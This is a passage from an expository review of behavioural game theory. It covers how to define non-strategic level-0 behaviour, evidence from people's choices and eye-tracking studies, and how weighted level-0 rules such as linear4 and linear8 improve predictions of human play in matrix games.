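Because of cases like this, the literature has two grades of "non-strategic". Wright and Leyton-Brown call a model "strongly nonstrategic" if it lacks at least one of the two properties. D'Eon and colleagues use a looser term from the 2022 version, "weakly non-strategic", for a model that is not equivalent to any quantal best response to an opponent who favours clearly dominant actions. Every strongly nonstrategic model is also weakly non-strategic, since a quantal best response of this kind has both properties.

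The two grades differ on an ordinary kind of generosity. A player might rule out any action that is worse than some other action by more than 5 points whatever Column does, then pick the remaining action that contains Column's highest payoff. Like many people, this player would give up a small amount to help Column, but not 1,000. The rule responds to both players' payoffs, so it is not strongly non-strategic. It is still weakly non-strategic, because it can choose a slightly dominated action with certainty, while quantal best response always gives such an action a lower probability than the action that dominates it.

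Generosity can also lead to the opposite mistake. Someone might predict Column's move from Column's payoffs and then choose the action that maximises the two players' total payoff against that move. This person is clearly thinking about what Column will do, but counts as strongly nonstrategic because they will accept a dominated action if Column gains enough. The problem arises because payoffs in experiments are usually amounts of money or points, whereas in game theory they are supposed to include everything a player cares about. Under the definition, concern for others then counts as a failure to respond to one's own interests.

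### How GameNet can reason strategically at level 0

The distinction matters in practice when a modeller lets a computer find the starting rule. *Deep learning for predicting human strategic behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) does this with a model it introduces, GameNet. This is a neural network, a chain of simple calculations whose weights a computer adjusts until the output matches people's choices. Its "feature layers" are meant to learn level-0 behaviour, and its "action response layers" then carry out the higher levels of reasoning, much as in QCH.

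The feature layers start with two tables, one for each player's payoffs. Each layer makes two copies of every table it receives, one with each number replaced by the largest in its row and the other with each number replaced by the largest in its column. The layer then forms new tables by adding up the originals and copies with adjustable weights, adding a constant and replacing negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the network adds up each row and converts the totals into probabilities with an exponential formula, like the one for quantal best response. It can also average several such predictions. The design works for tables of any size, and listing the actions in a different order does not change their probabilities.

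These operations are enough to respond to a best-case opponent. D'Eon and colleagues prove this by giving the weights for a three-layer network. To see how the network works in the stag hunt, suppose the modeller sets the weights for payoffs between 0 and 20, with unequal payoffs at least 1 point apart.

1. The network finds the other hunter's best possible payoff from each action, which is 10 for Stag and 7 for Hare.
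2. It finds the larger of these, 10.
3. It subtracts that 10 from each best payoff, divides by the minimum gap of 1, adds 1 and replaces negative results with zero. This gives 1 for Stag and 0 for Hare, which marks Stag as the best-case opponent's choice.
4. It takes the table of the hunter's own payoffs, adds 20 in the marked column, subtracts 20 everywhere and again replaces negative results with zero. Only the payoffs against Stag remain, 10 from Stag and 7 from Hare.
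5. It converts 10 and 7 into probabilities, and Stag gets 95%.

This is a quantal best response with λ at 1 to an opponent who follows the best-case rule. Now suppose that a hare is worth 12 to the other hunter, while the first hunter's payoffs stay the same. The mark moves to Hare, the remaining payoffs are 0 from Stag and 7 from Hare, and the same network gives Stag a probability of 0.1%. (The formal proof assumes that no two payoffs are equal, so that the best case is unique. The stag hunt has some equal payoffs, but the steps work because the other hunter's two best cases differ.)

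The construction shows what GameNet's feature layers can do, but does not establish that a network trained on people's choices does it. Still, the possibility makes the results hard to interpret. Hartford and colleagues found that GameNet predicted best without its action response layers. This could have meant that people do not reason in steps, or that the feature layers were already modelling that step-by-step reasoning.

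ElementaryNet, which d'Eon and colleagues built in response, keeps the flexible layers but gives each set of them a single table of scores. Step 3 requires the other player's payoffs, and step 4 requires the chooser's own. Layers that receive only one player's payoffs can't do both steps, and neither can layers that receive sums or differences, because they can't separate the two payoffs. The network averages the predictions from the different scores at the end, so it is a mixture of elementary models and the proof for mixtures applies to it.

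### Is level 1 strategic?

In most hierarchical models, strategic reasoning is supposed to begin at level 1. With a uniform start, however, a level-1 player chooses the action with the highest average payoff,

(1/m) · Σ u(a, b),

where the sum runs over the other player's m actions. The other player's payoffs do not appear in the formula. In Games 1 and 2, Up and Down both average 5 for Row, so the level-1 player is indifferent in both games and does not react when Column's better action changes. As Wright and Leyton-Brown point out, this makes level 1 with a uniform start strongly nonstrategic. Level 1 with a best-case start is strategic, because a best-case Column plays L in Game 1 and R in Game 2, and Row's best response moves from Up to Down.

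It seems odd to call the uniform-based level-1 player non-strategic. Someone who chooses 33 in the guessing game because they expect an average of 50 has formed a belief about other people and responded to it, which a level-0 player is not supposed to do. A definition based only on payoffs and choices cannot take account of that belief.

On the other hand, this belief does not depend on what the other players want. The level-1 player would hold the same belief and make the same choice if a machine were picking the opponent's actions at random. Someone who adds up their own payoffs in each row and picks the row with the largest total would also make the same choice, so no set of choices could distinguish the two people.

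The definition is therefore a good way to tell whether a model uses the opponent's incentives, but it does not reliably show whether a person is thinking about the opponent. It also classifies a rule by its behaviour across all games, so it cannot classify a single choice. For example, the worst-case rule, if it allows randomising, gives an equilibrium strategy in any two-player zero-sum game. A person who follows it in every game is still non-strategic by the definition, because they act as if the opponent were trying to harm them even in the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating.

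The reclassification greatly changes how to interpret a fitted model. In a cognitive hierarchy with τ at 1.5 and a uniform start, more than half of the population is non-strategic by this definition, because level 1 counts along with level 0. With a best-case start, only the 22% at level 0 are non-strategic. A player who always picks the action with the highest average payoff is at level 1 if the modeller assumes a uniform start, but could be at level 0 if the modeller's starting rules include that one.

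## Do individual players' choices and eye movements fit these rules?

A single choice rarely shows which rule a person followed, so researchers look for a consistent pattern across many games. They compare the person's choices with those each rule implies, and they record which payoffs the person looks at before choosing.

### Inferring a type from many choices

A type is a rule with some allowance for mistakes. In the simplest version, a person of type t follows the rule except for a fixed rate of errors, which fall equally on the other actions. If the person chose a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in n games, the probability of those choices is

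L(t) = P(a₁ | t) · P(a₂ | t) · … · P(aₙ | t).

Write p(t) for the share of type t in the population. The probability that this person is of type t is then

p(t) · L(t) / Σ p(s) · L(s),

where the sum runs over all the types s that the researcher allows. Nobody knows the shares beforehand, so researchers pick the shares and error rates that make everybody's choices, taken together, most probable.

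For example, with 18 games of three actions each and an error rate of 20%, each choice that matches a type multiplies that type's L by 0.8, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. If someone matches the welfare rule in 14 games and the best-case rule in 9, L is 8⁵, or about 33,000, times as high for the welfare rule. Even if best-case players were three times as common in the population as welfare players, the odds would be about 11,000 to 1 in favour of the welfare rule.

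Only games in which two rules pick different actions help show which rule a player follows. If there is only one such game, the evidence is a single choice, giving odds of 8 to 1, and one mistake by the player reverses those odds. If there are none, as with the optimist and the level-1 player in Costa-Gomes and colleagues' 18 games, the players' choices cannot distinguish the two rules, however many people take part.

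Whether players fit these rules also depends on which types the researcher allows. Wright and Leyton-Brown explain that Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model sorts people into levels 0, 1 and 2, with level-0 players choosing uniformly at random, and that an extended version adds an equilibrium player. Wright and Leyton-Brown list 400 choices in 10 games from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment and 576 choices in 12 games from their 1995 experiment, equivalent to 40 and 48 people playing every game.

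That model does not include a type that follows the welfare rule. Suppose a player follows this rule without a mistake in 12 three-action games, and it agrees with level 1 in 6 of them. If level-1 players make errors 20% of the time, these choices are about seven times more probable under random choice than under level 1. A researcher who allowed only those two types would conclude that a perfectly consistent player was choosing at random.

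Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared a larger set of nine types, five of them strategic and the other four Altruistic, Pessimistic, Optimistic and Naïve. They had 1,566 choices, equivalent to 87 people playing all 18 games. According to a summary in *Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games* (Polonio and Coricelli, 2019), most participants behaved as the level-k model predicts, so at most a minority fit the Altruistic and Pessimistic types. The result is weaker evidence about the Optimistic (best-case) type, because it overlaps with level 1.

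Polonio and Coricelli also describe two later experiments. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) compared five types, including an Optimistic one, in 14 other games and found that level 1 described the choices best. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) used two-person guessing games and could identify about half of their participants as following level 1, level 2, level 3 or equilibrium. The other half rarely chose dominated actions, but none of the types described them well.

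### What each rule requires a player to look at

Choices that fit two rules equally well may still come from different calculations. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore hid the payoffs on a computer screen, so participants had to look up each number, and recorded their searches. They worked out one or more search patterns for each type. For example, someone who never looks up the other player's payoffs cannot be calculating totals.

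Eye-tracking studies leave all the payoffs visible and record how the player's gaze jumps between them. Zonca, Coricelli and Polonio (2020), in *Gaze patterns disclose the link between cognitive reflection and sophistication*, distinguish five useful comparisons. In the five-action game, Row can compare their own payoffs along one action (10 and 0 for A), which helps to find the highest average. Row can also compare them across actions (10, 5, 1, 8 and 3 when Column plays L), which helps to find dominated actions. Row can make the same two comparisons among Column's payoffs, and can also compare the two players' payoffs within one outcome, such as 8 and 6.

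The starting rules then call for different eye movements.

| Rule | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Best-case | Own payoffs in any order, to find the largest |
| Worst-case, or highest average | Own payoffs along each action |
| Minimax regret | Own payoffs across actions |
| Symmetric | Own payoffs in the outcomes where both players do the same thing |
| Opponent-payoff | The other player's payoffs only |
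| Welfare or fairness | The two payoffs within each outcome |
| Level 2 with a uniform start | The other player's payoffs along each of their actions, then own payoffs against the predicted move |

Several rules share a row or differ only slightly, so gaze can narrow the possibilities but often can't identify a single rule. The way researchers count eye movements can also make the rules harder to tell apart. Polonio and Coricelli leave out diagonal jumps between a player's own payoffs, such as from the 10 in A to the 4 in B, because these jumps don't help a player find averages or dominated actions. But a player using the best-case rule would make some of these jumps while searching for the largest number, and a player using the symmetric rule would make almost no others.

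Reading habits could also produce some of the patterns. People tend to scan a screen from left to right, and a row player's payoffs for one action run in that direction. Polonio and Coricelli reduce this worry by also tracking column players, whose payoffs for one action run from top to bottom.

### Three ways of looking at a game

Polonio, Di Guida and Coricelli (2015), in *Strategic sophistication and attention in games*, grouped people by their eye movements in one class of two-action games and then predicted their choices in other classes. Each person's way of looking stayed much the same across classes. People who compared mainly their own payoffs chose like level-1 players with a uniform start. People who spread their attention over the whole table chose like level-2 players. A third group compared the two payoffs within each outcome and treated the game as a coordination problem, even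 when the opponent had a dominant action. The three groups were about the same size.

Polonio and Coricelli followed this with a study of 70 students and 18 three-action games, including the 14 from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. The students chose an action in each game and, in a separate task, estimated how likely the opponent was to take each action. A statistical procedure grouped the students by their eye movements in both tasks and determined the number of groups. Because the procedure did not use the students' choices, the researchers could check whether those who looked at the games in the same way also chose in the same way.

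They compared the choices with level 1 and level 2, both with a uniform start, and with two models of concern for the other player. The first, inequity aversion, penalises unequal payoffs. The second, "prosociality", adds the two payoffs and subtracts the gap between them.

| Most common comparison while choosing | People | Best-fitting model | Choices matched | Best responses to own stated beliefs |
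|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other's payoffs along an action (48%) | 7 | Level 2 | 75% | 79% |
| Mixed | 17 | Level 2 | 58% | 59% |
| Own payoffs along an action (71%) | 7 | Level 1 | 86% | 57% |
| Own payoffs along an action (46%) | 17 | Level 1 | 70% | 53% |
| Two payoffs within an outcome (40%) | 14 | Prosociality | 65% | 54% |
| Two payoffs within an outcome (69%) | 8 | Level 1, narrowly | 57% | 59% |

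Level 1 was the best single model for the whole sample, matching 56% of choices, compared with a third for random choice. Giving each group its own best-fitting model raises the figure to about 67%, although this picks the models after seeing the choices. Levels 1 and 2 also overlap, recommending the same action to a row player in 8 of the 18 games.

About a third of the students looked and chose roughly like level-2 players, and another third looked mainly at their own payoffs. The remaining 22 compared payoffs within outcomes, but only 14 chose as the prosociality model predicts. These shares are rough, because some groups have only seven or eight members and all the students came from one university, Trento in Italy.

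Devetag, Di Guida and Polonio (2015), in *An eye-tracking study of feature-based choice in one-shot games*, found similar differences at the same university. They tracked 40 row players in 30 three-action games. On average, 56% of the players' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, fell on their own payoffs. Ten players directed at least 80% of their fixations there, and six of those ten at least 95%. The players fell into five groups. Four of the groups, with 31 players in total, had a clear favourite comparison, and the nine players in the fifth had no obvious method.

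Neither study found a group that followed the opponent-payoff rule. The seven students in the table who looked most at the other player's payoffs turned to their own near the end, and compared them mainly in the column that a level-1 opponent would choose. A player who predicts the opponent's move and then responds to it would do the same. No group relied mainly on comparing their own payoffs across actions, the comparison that minimax regret needs.

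### Own payoffs: best case, worst case or average?

Players who look mainly at their own payoffs could be following any of several rules, but their choices in some games can help distinguish these rules. Four of Polonio and Coricelli's games are weak-link games, three-action versions of the stag hunt in which both players prefer one equilibrium to the other two. In a standard weak-link game, this equilibrium also contains each player's highest payoff, so a best-case player would choose the action that could lead to it. The 24 students who looked mainly at their own payoffs chose that action only 18% of the time and the action with the highest average payoff 77% of the time.

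This is strong evidence against the best-case rule for these students. It does not exclude the worst-case rule, which in such games often selects the action with the highest average payoff, as it does with Hare in the stag hunt.

Devetag and colleagues provide a better test of caution. They took the action with the highest average payoff and changed how widely its payoffs were spread, while keeping the average the same in all but one game. For example, an action that pays 35 whatever the opponent does might instead pay 60, 35 or 10. A wider spread should make the action more attractive to a best-case player and less attractive to a worst-case player, but should not affect a level-1 player with a uniform start.

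Across all players, the action with the highest average payoff became less popular as its payoffs spread out, so some players were avoiding low payoffs, either because they followed a worst-case rule or because they disliked risk. But the players who looked mainly at their own payoffs chose this action almost 95% of the time. Even if every exception occurred in the third of the games with the widest spread, they would still have chosen it about 85% of the time in those games, so most of the caution must have come from other players.

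The uniform start also makes this caution look like a tendency to think less when the risk is greater. When Devetag and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy to their data, the average number of steps, τ, fell from 0.94 in the games with the narrowest spread to 0.42 in those with the widest. The model cannot represent people who avoid a risky action, so it counts them as choosing at random.

Averaging is therefore the best-supported rule for people who look mainly at their own payoffs. These people could be at level 1, responding to an opponent they expect to play randomly, or at level 0, simply scoring actions. Their choices cannot distinguish the two, but their stated beliefs can help. Someone who expects a random opponent should give each of three actions a probability of about a third. Yet when Polonio and Coricelli asked these 24 students for their beliefs, the students studied the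 opponent's payoffs and gave the action with the highest average payoff for the opponent a probability of 64% in one group and 54% in the other.

Half of the 70 students stated their beliefs in all 18 games before choosing any actions, and their choices fitted their beliefs no better than those of the students who chose first. The mismatch therefore probably didn't arise because students hadn't thought about the opponent until someone asked. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, who had found a similar mismatch, suggested that people see a game differently when choosing than when predicting. If so, people could hold one belief while choosing and report another later. But the simpler explanation is that many apparent level-1 players average their own payoffs without using any belief about the opponent.

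Differences in ability support the same conclusion. Zonca and colleagues gave students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Students with low scores made fewer of the comparisons among the other player's payoffs that are needed to predict that player's move. Devetag and colleagues found that people who could repeat longer strings of digits made more of these comparisons (correlation 0.53). If players ignored the opponent's payoffs because they had concluded that opponents choose at random, it would not be obvious why they also tended to remember fewer digits.

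### Two payoffs in one outcome: total, equality or both?

Comparing the two payoffs within an outcome is even more ambiguous. Suppose that a player can choose between actions whose best outcomes are (3, 3), (8, 6) and (20, 0). The fairness rule picks the first and the welfare rule picks the third. The prosociality score picks the second, because

u + v − |u − v| = 2 · min(u, v),

which gives 6, 12 and 0. A player who uses this score looks for the outcome in which the worse-off player gets the most. All three players need to compare the same pairs of numbers. So does a rival who wants to get as far ahead as possible and picks (20, 0). Devetag and colleagues accept that this pattern fits a concern with sums or with differences, and add that it also fits a search for an outcome that simply stands out.

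The weak-link games are symmetric, so every action contains an outcome with equal payoffs, and the fairness rule predicts that players choose each of the three actions 33% of the time. The 14 students in the prosocial group chose the action that leads to the jointly best equilibrium 86% of the time, which excludes a rule based only on equality. The prosociality score, the welfare rule and the symmetric rule all select this action, so the result does not distinguish the first from the other two. The evidence is weaker in the other 14 games, where prosociality matches 59% of this group's choices and level 1 matches 46%.

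Devetag and colleagues varied the size and equality of the payoffs in their games. Half of the games had an "attractor", an outcome in the centre of the table with high, equal payoffs that neither player could improve on without harming the other. In three types of game, they removed the attractor by making its payoffs both unequal and much smaller, and significantly fewer people chose the action containing that outcome. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, they made the payoffs unequal but not much smaller. Fewer people chose the action again, but they do not list this difference among the significant ones. The size of the payoffs may therefore matter more than their equality.

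Equality still seems to matter. Devetag and colleagues cite earlier work by Di Guida and Devetag, in which the Altruistic type, who aims for the largest total payoff, described people well only when the outcome with the largest total also had high and equal payoffs. That counts against a pure welfare rule. A score such as prosociality, which rewards a large total and penalises a gap between the players' payoffs, fits both results better than either the welfare rule or the fairness rule alone.

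Any such rule would still have to explain why, when the attractor was missing, the people who compared payoffs within outcomes tended to switch to the action with their own highest average payoff. A strict welfare player would have looked for the next largest total payoff, and a strict fairness player for the next smallest gap between payoffs. These people seem instead to have looked for an outcome that was clearly good for both players, and to have pursued their own payoff when they found none.

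The eight students who made within-outcome comparisons most often show most clearly why a player's rule should not be inferred from eye movements alone. These comparisons made up 69% of their relevant eye movements, against 40% in the prosocial group, which would suggest that they were the most cooperative students in the experiment. Yet in the weak-link games they chose the jointly best action only 31% of the time and the level-1 action 63% of the time.

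Attention to another person's payoff can still accompany concern for that person. In *Decision Processes in Prosocial vs. Proself Individuals*, Maeda and Hashimoto tracked where 123 people looked during a standard test of how much weight they give to their own and a partner's outcomes. The 82 people the test classed as prosocial spent more time looking at the partner's outcomes than the 41 it classed as self-interested, although both groups looked mostly at their own. This difference between group averages doesn't show whether a prosocial person was adding the payoffs or comparing them.

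People who compare payoffs within outcomes may also have beliefs about what the opponent will do. The 14 students in Polonio and Coricelli's prosocial group put the probability that their opponent would also make the prosocial choice at 52% on average. But their own choices were best responses to their stated beliefs only 54% of the time, so they were not simply predicting cooperation and then maximising their own payoff.

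## Which combination of rules best predicts play across many games?

The eye-tracking studies found groups of players who looked at games in different ways and chose differently, so no single starting rule is likely to describe a whole population. A modeller can give each candidate rule a weight, estimate the weights from people's choices, and then test the predictions on other choices. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this in 2014, and again in 2019 with more data and a stricter test.

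### The data and the test

The 2019 study pools ten experiments with 142 two-player games, 91 of them symmetric. Wright and Leyton-Brown report 13,863 choices, although the totals they list for the ten experiments add up to 14,133. Cooper and Van Huyck's 2003 experiment supplies 2,992 choices from only eight games, more than seven times as many choices as Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiment supplies from ten games. A point was worth ten times as much in some experiments as in others, so Wright and Leyton-Brown converted every payoff into expected US cents before estimating λ.

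They divided the games at random into ten parts, estimated the model's parameters from nine of them, and calculated how probable the model made the choices in the tenth. They used each part once as the test, and repeated the procedure for ten random divisions. A rule therefore improves the result only if it helps to predict play in games that were not used for estimation. The 2014 test was easier because they divided choices rather than games, so a model could do well by fitting the peculiarities of games that appeared in both the estimation and test data.

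Wright and Leyton-Brown score a model by dividing the probability it gives to all the choices in a test part by the probability of those choices if everyone picked at random. When they added different combinations of starting rules to QCH, all the ratios lay between 10^108 and 10^122. The ratios are this large because a part contains nearly 1,400 choices. The model makes a typical choice about 1.20 times as probable as random picking does at the bottom of this range, and about 1.22 times at the top. In a three-action game, that means giving the action a person chose a probability of 40% or 41%, rather than 33%.

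### How the weights work

Six all-or-nothing rules competed in the 2019 study: best-case, worst-case, minimax regret, welfare, fairness and symmetric. Let f(a) be 1 if rule f recommends action a, and 0 if it does not. Each rule has a weight w_f, and a noise weight w₀ takes whatever remains, so that all the weights add up to 1. A level-0 player then chooses a with probability

P₀(a) = [w₀ + Σ w_f · f(a)] / Σ [w₀ + Σ w_f · f(b)],

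where the inner sums run over the rules and the outer sum runs over all the available actions b.

Before applying the formula, Wright and Leyton-Brown drop any rule that does not distinguish between the actions in the game. Their example has two actions and two rules, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for noise. The heavier rule recommends both actions and the lighter one recommends only the first. If both rules were kept, the actions would score 1.0 and 0.7, giving probabilities of 59% and 41%. The heavier rule gives no reason to prefer either action, so it is dropped, which leaves scores of 0.4 and 0.1 and probabilities of 80% and 20%.

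This step assumes that people who find one consideration unhelpful turn to another instead of choosing more randomly. The 2014 results support this hypothesis, since predictions became much worse when Wright and Leyton-Brown left the step out. They also adjust slightly for ties, so that actions that tie under a rule share its weight.

We can apply the formula to the five-action game with illustrative weights of 0.5 for noise, 0.25 for fairness, 0.15 for the best-case rule, and 0.05 each for the worst-case and symmetric rules. Their order matches that of the fitted weights. The symmetric rule drops out because the game is not symmetric.

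| Action | Recommended by | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best-case | 0.65 | 22% |
| B | Worst-case | 0.55 | 19% |
| C | No rule | 0.50 | 17% |
| D | No rule | 0.50 | 17% |
| E | Fairness | 0.75 | 25% |

The most likely choice is E, although B dominates it. The probabilities are all fairly similar because the formula adds the noise weight of 0.5 once for each of the five actions. Noise therefore contributes 2.5 of the total score of 2.95, which makes 85% of this player's behaviour random. In a two-action game where the same three rules applied, the figure would be 69%.

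Even this slight tilt can change what higher levels do. All three rules recommend L to Column, so Column's level 0 chooses L 66% of the time. Row's expected payoff against that opponent is 6.6 from A and 6.3 from D, so Row's level 1 chooses A, whereas it would choose D against a uniform opponent.

### The four rules that predicted best

Wright and Leyton-Brown tried every subset of the six rules as the starting point for QCH. The best predictions came from four of them together: best-case, worst-case, fairness and symmetric. They call this combination linear4.

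Adding the welfare rule, minimax regret or both made predictions of new games worse, although each addition improved the fit to the games used for estimation. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which an extra parameter fits chance patterns in one set of games that do not recur in another.

In 2014 they had reached the opposite conclusion about the welfare and regret rules. That study used all the rules except the symmetric one, and leaving out any of the five worsened the predictions. Starting from the five rules instead of uniform play made the choices in a test portion of the data 100 million times as probable, or about 6% more probable per choice. Welfare and regret may have helped then because the test was easier and gave less protection against overfitting to particular games. The welfare rule may also have accounted for some play that the symmetric rule would have explained.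 Even in 2014, welfare and regret had very small weights.

Within linear4, fairness has by far the largest weight of the four rules, followed by the best-case rule. The worst-case and symmetric rules have small, almost identical weights, and noise has nearly half the total weight. Yet the symmetric rule predicted best when used alone. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that fairness predicts better where it applies but applies in fewer games.

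In a symmetric game, as in the weak-link games, every action contains an outcome with equal payoffs, so the fairness rule recommends them all and the model drops it. Fairness can therefore affect the predictions only in the 51 games that are not symmetric. The model drops the symmetric rule in those games, so that rule can affect the predictions only in the other 91. The two rules also made the best pair, which makes sense if each covers the games that the other cannot.

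Linear4 is in effect two models with three rules each. In the stag hunt, where fairness drops out, Stag scores 0.70 under the illustrative weights (noise, best-case and symmetric) and Hare scores 0.55 (noise and worst-case), so level 0 chooses Stag 56% of the time. A level-1 player with λ at 0.5 then chooses Stag 33% of the time, compared with 27% when level 0 plays uniformly.

The large weight on fairness is therefore no evidence that fairness matters more than the symmetric rule, because the two are never weighed against each other in the same game. The weight also depends heavily on a few games. Cooper and Van Huyck's eight games supply roughly two-fifths of all the choices in asymmetric games, so anything unusual about them could affect it. In 2014, Wright and Leyton-Brown also fitted their model separately to an experiment by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer and found broadly similar results.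 This offers some reassurance, but only five of the games in that experiment are asymmetric.

The division between the two kinds of game may also explain a result that surprised Wright and Leyton-Brown in 2014. They tried a simpler model, "ordered veto", in which a player checks the rules in a fixed order and follows the first that distinguishes between the actions. It is appealing because people often seem to look for one good reason instead of weighing several. The best version used only fairness and the best-case rule. If fairness comes first, it decides many of the asymmetric games and leaves all the symmetric ones to the best-case rule. Ordered veto predicted better than a uniform start but substantially worse than the weighted formula.

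### Searching a larger set of models

Trying every subset is practical for six rules, but not once each rule also has a graded version and the modeller can combine the scores in several ways. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore used an automated search. The program tests a model, updates its forecast of how well untested models would do, and uses the forecast to pick the next one. It examined 1,766 models in all, using two random divisions of the data. In each division, they used 80% of the data to estimate the models, 10% to guide the search and 10% for a final test.

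Wright and Leyton-Brown reported an earlier search in a preprint of the study, *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016). They also arrived at linear4 there, although they built it up from the best pair of rules instead of trying every subset. The table shows which rules the best model contained in each search.

| Search | All-or-nothing rules | Graded rules |
|---|---|---|
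| 2016 | Best-case, worst-case, fairness, symmetric | All six |
| 2019, first division | Best-case, welfare, symmetric | Best-case, worst-case, fairness, symmetric |
| 2019, second division | Best-case, fairness, symmetric | Best-case, worst-case, symmetric |

All three models include the best-case and symmetric rules in both forms, along with the graded worst-case rule. They differ in the rules that combine both players' payoffs. In the 2019 searches, one division of the data favoured the all-or-nothing welfare rule and the other favoured fairness. The evidence for fairness over welfare is therefore weaker than linear4 alone suggests, and it could change with a different collection of games.

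The confidence intervals in the 2019 comparison of subsets measure only how much a model's score varies when Wright and Leyton-Brown divide the same 142 games differently. Scores might vary much more if a new collection contained other kinds of games, so the intervals do not establish which combination of rules predicts best across games in general.

The best models mixed the two forms of rule, so Wright and Leyton-Brown added a graded version of each rule in linear4. The resulting model, linear8, predicted better than any model from the search in the first division and as well as the best one in the second. They then removed graded fairness, whose weight they could not estimate precisely from the data, and the remaining seven rules (linear7) predicted just as well.

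Graded fairness may have performed poorly partly because of its formula, which divides 1 by an action's smallest payoff gap. In a symmetric game that gap is zero for every action, so the score is undefined and cannot favour any of them. The poor result is therefore not strong evidence that people ignore the size of payoff gaps.

In linear8, by contrast, graded versions of the best-case and worst-case rules have the largest weights. The noise weight is almost zero, down from nearly half in linear4. Much of the play that looked random under linear4 may therefore have been people choosing actions whose best or worst case was good but not the best available. However, in 2014, models that used only graded rules tended to predict worse than models that used only all-or-nothing ones.

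The two graded rules may also be approximating a third rule, which is to average an action's payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown leave averaging to level 1, so it was not among the candidates. If the other player has two actions, an action's best and worst payoffs add up to twice its average payoff. A player who gave both equal weight would then choose much like someone who averages, and the fitted weights are similar. (The match is not exact if the model first rescales each rule's scores to the same total, as linear4 does.) Averaging was the best-supported rule for the people in the eye-tracking studies who looked mainly at their own payoffs.

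### Do the rules help other models?

Wright and Leyton-Brown selected the rules by how well they worked in QCH, so the rules might only have compensated for some weakness of that model. To check this, they also tried linear4, linear7 and linear8 in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. Predictions improved more in both than they had in QCH. QCH was well ahead of the other two models with a uniform starting rule, but the three were much closer with the richer rules. Some of QCH's advantage in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from being less affected by a poor starting rule.

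In the 2014 study, Wright and Leyton-Brown also tested their five rules on the experiment by Rogers and colleagues, which they had set aside until they had chosen the rules. The rules improved all three models there too. Because they estimated the weights again for this test, the result supports the choice of rules but does not show that weights from one set of experiments would work in another.

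Neither study included the opponent-payoff rule as a candidate, so its absence from linear4 doesn't show how well it predicts. In 2014, Wright and Leyton-Brown also tested features of a game's presentation, such as which action comes first and whether a payoff is a round number. Many of these features predicted well, but Wright and Leyton-Brown left them out because they wanted a model based only on payoffs and did not always know how the original experimenters had displayed the games.

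The pooled weights also do not show how any one person plays. A weight of 0.25 on fairness could mean that every level-0 player sometimes looks for equal payoffs, or that some always do and others never do. Both cases can give the same prediction for the population.

### Recovering a hidden value from people's choices

The ten experiments include many games designed to make a point. Goeree and Holt, for instance, took games in which people play close to equilibrium and changed them slightly so that people no longer did. *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (Chui, Hartline and Wright, 2023) instead used games with random payoffs and tested the starting rules in a different way.

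Economists often want to estimate how much people value something from their actions, such as their bids in an auction. This requires a model that links values to choices, and a poor model can give a badly wrong estimate. Chui and colleagues set up a case in which they knew the true values.

In their main experiment, 185 people recruited online played 24 symmetric games with three actions each and payoffs between 0 and 100. The players saw ordinary payoff tables. Afterwards, the researchers rewrote each payoff as a quantity of an imaginary good plus a sum of money:

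payoff = v · x + p,

where x is the number of units, v is the value of one unit and p is the money, which can be negative. If v is 10, a payoff of 70 might become 4 units and 30 in money. The researchers then treated v as unknown and looked for the value at which each model made the players' choices most probable. A guess of 20 would turn the 70 into 110, and would distort other payoffs by different amounts. They repeated this for five true values between 5 and 80, with 25 random rewritings for each.

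The starting rule, quantal-linear4, combines graded versions of the best-case, worst-case, fairness and welfare rules, with the welfare rule replacing the symmetric one. Each rule's scores pass through the exponential formula from quantal best response, with a precision parameter of their own. The level-0 prediction is a weighted average of the four results and a uniform random choice. If the weight on the uniform choice (the noise weight) is 0.5, half of level-0 behaviour is random.

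Chui and colleagues combined this starting rule with QCH and with quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In QRE, every player makes a quantal best response to how the others actually behave, so beliefs are correct even though choices are noisy. When QRE includes level-0 players, the other players take them into account. The table shows the average estimation error for three of the five true values, and how often the estimate was within 10% of the true value across all five.

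| Strategic players | Level-0 players | Error, v = 5 | Error, v = 20 | Error, v = 80 | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None | 1,041% | 64% | 20% | 12% |
| QRE | None | 14% | 11% | 10% | 50% |
| QRE | Uniform | 827% | 37% | 10% | 33% |
| QCH | Uniform | 193% | 12% | 8% | 52% |
| QRE | Graded rules | 8% | 6% | 7% | 70% |
| QCH | Graded rules | 6% | 5% | 5% | 84% |
| None | Graded rules | 13% | 12% | 12% | 45% |

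The graded rules gave much better estimates of the good's true value, v, than the uniform start did, especially when v was low. One reason is that players who choose uniformly would behave the same way whatever v was, so a choice attributed to them provides no information about v.

With the graded rules, switching between QCH and QRE changed the average error by at most 2 percentage points. Replacing the uniform start with the graded rules in QCH reduced the average error by 3 to 187 points. Strategic players still mattered, because treating everyone as level 0 about doubled the errors.

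Chui and colleagues also checked whether the models could predict how much people would earn. They estimated the value and the other parameters from half of the games, then predicted average earnings in the other half. QCH's predictions were off by 7% to 12% with the graded rules and by 11% to 586% with a uniform start.

The original linear4 never came within 10% of the true value, but we can learn little from this failure about how people choose. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a tiny change in the guessed value can switch the recommended action, so the predicted probabilities jump. Because of these jumps, the software that searched for the best value often settled on one that fitted artificial data worse than the true value did.

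The experiment also cannot show whether fairness or welfare is the better rule. All 24 games are symmetric, so at the true payoffs the graded fairness rule gives all three actions the same probability, as random choice does. Moving the weight from fairness to noise would therefore not change how well the model fits the players' choices.

Chui and colleagues do not list the fitted weights. Chui (2023) acknowledges in a master's thesis on the same project, *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, that more than one set of parameters might fit the data. The good estimates of v therefore support a starting rule that responds to payoffs, but do not show how much each of the four rules contributes.

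The thesis adds a test on 86 three-action games from older experiments. The errors were similar to those in the main experiment, though less certain because fewer people had played each game. These games are also symmetric, so they give no better evidence about fairness.

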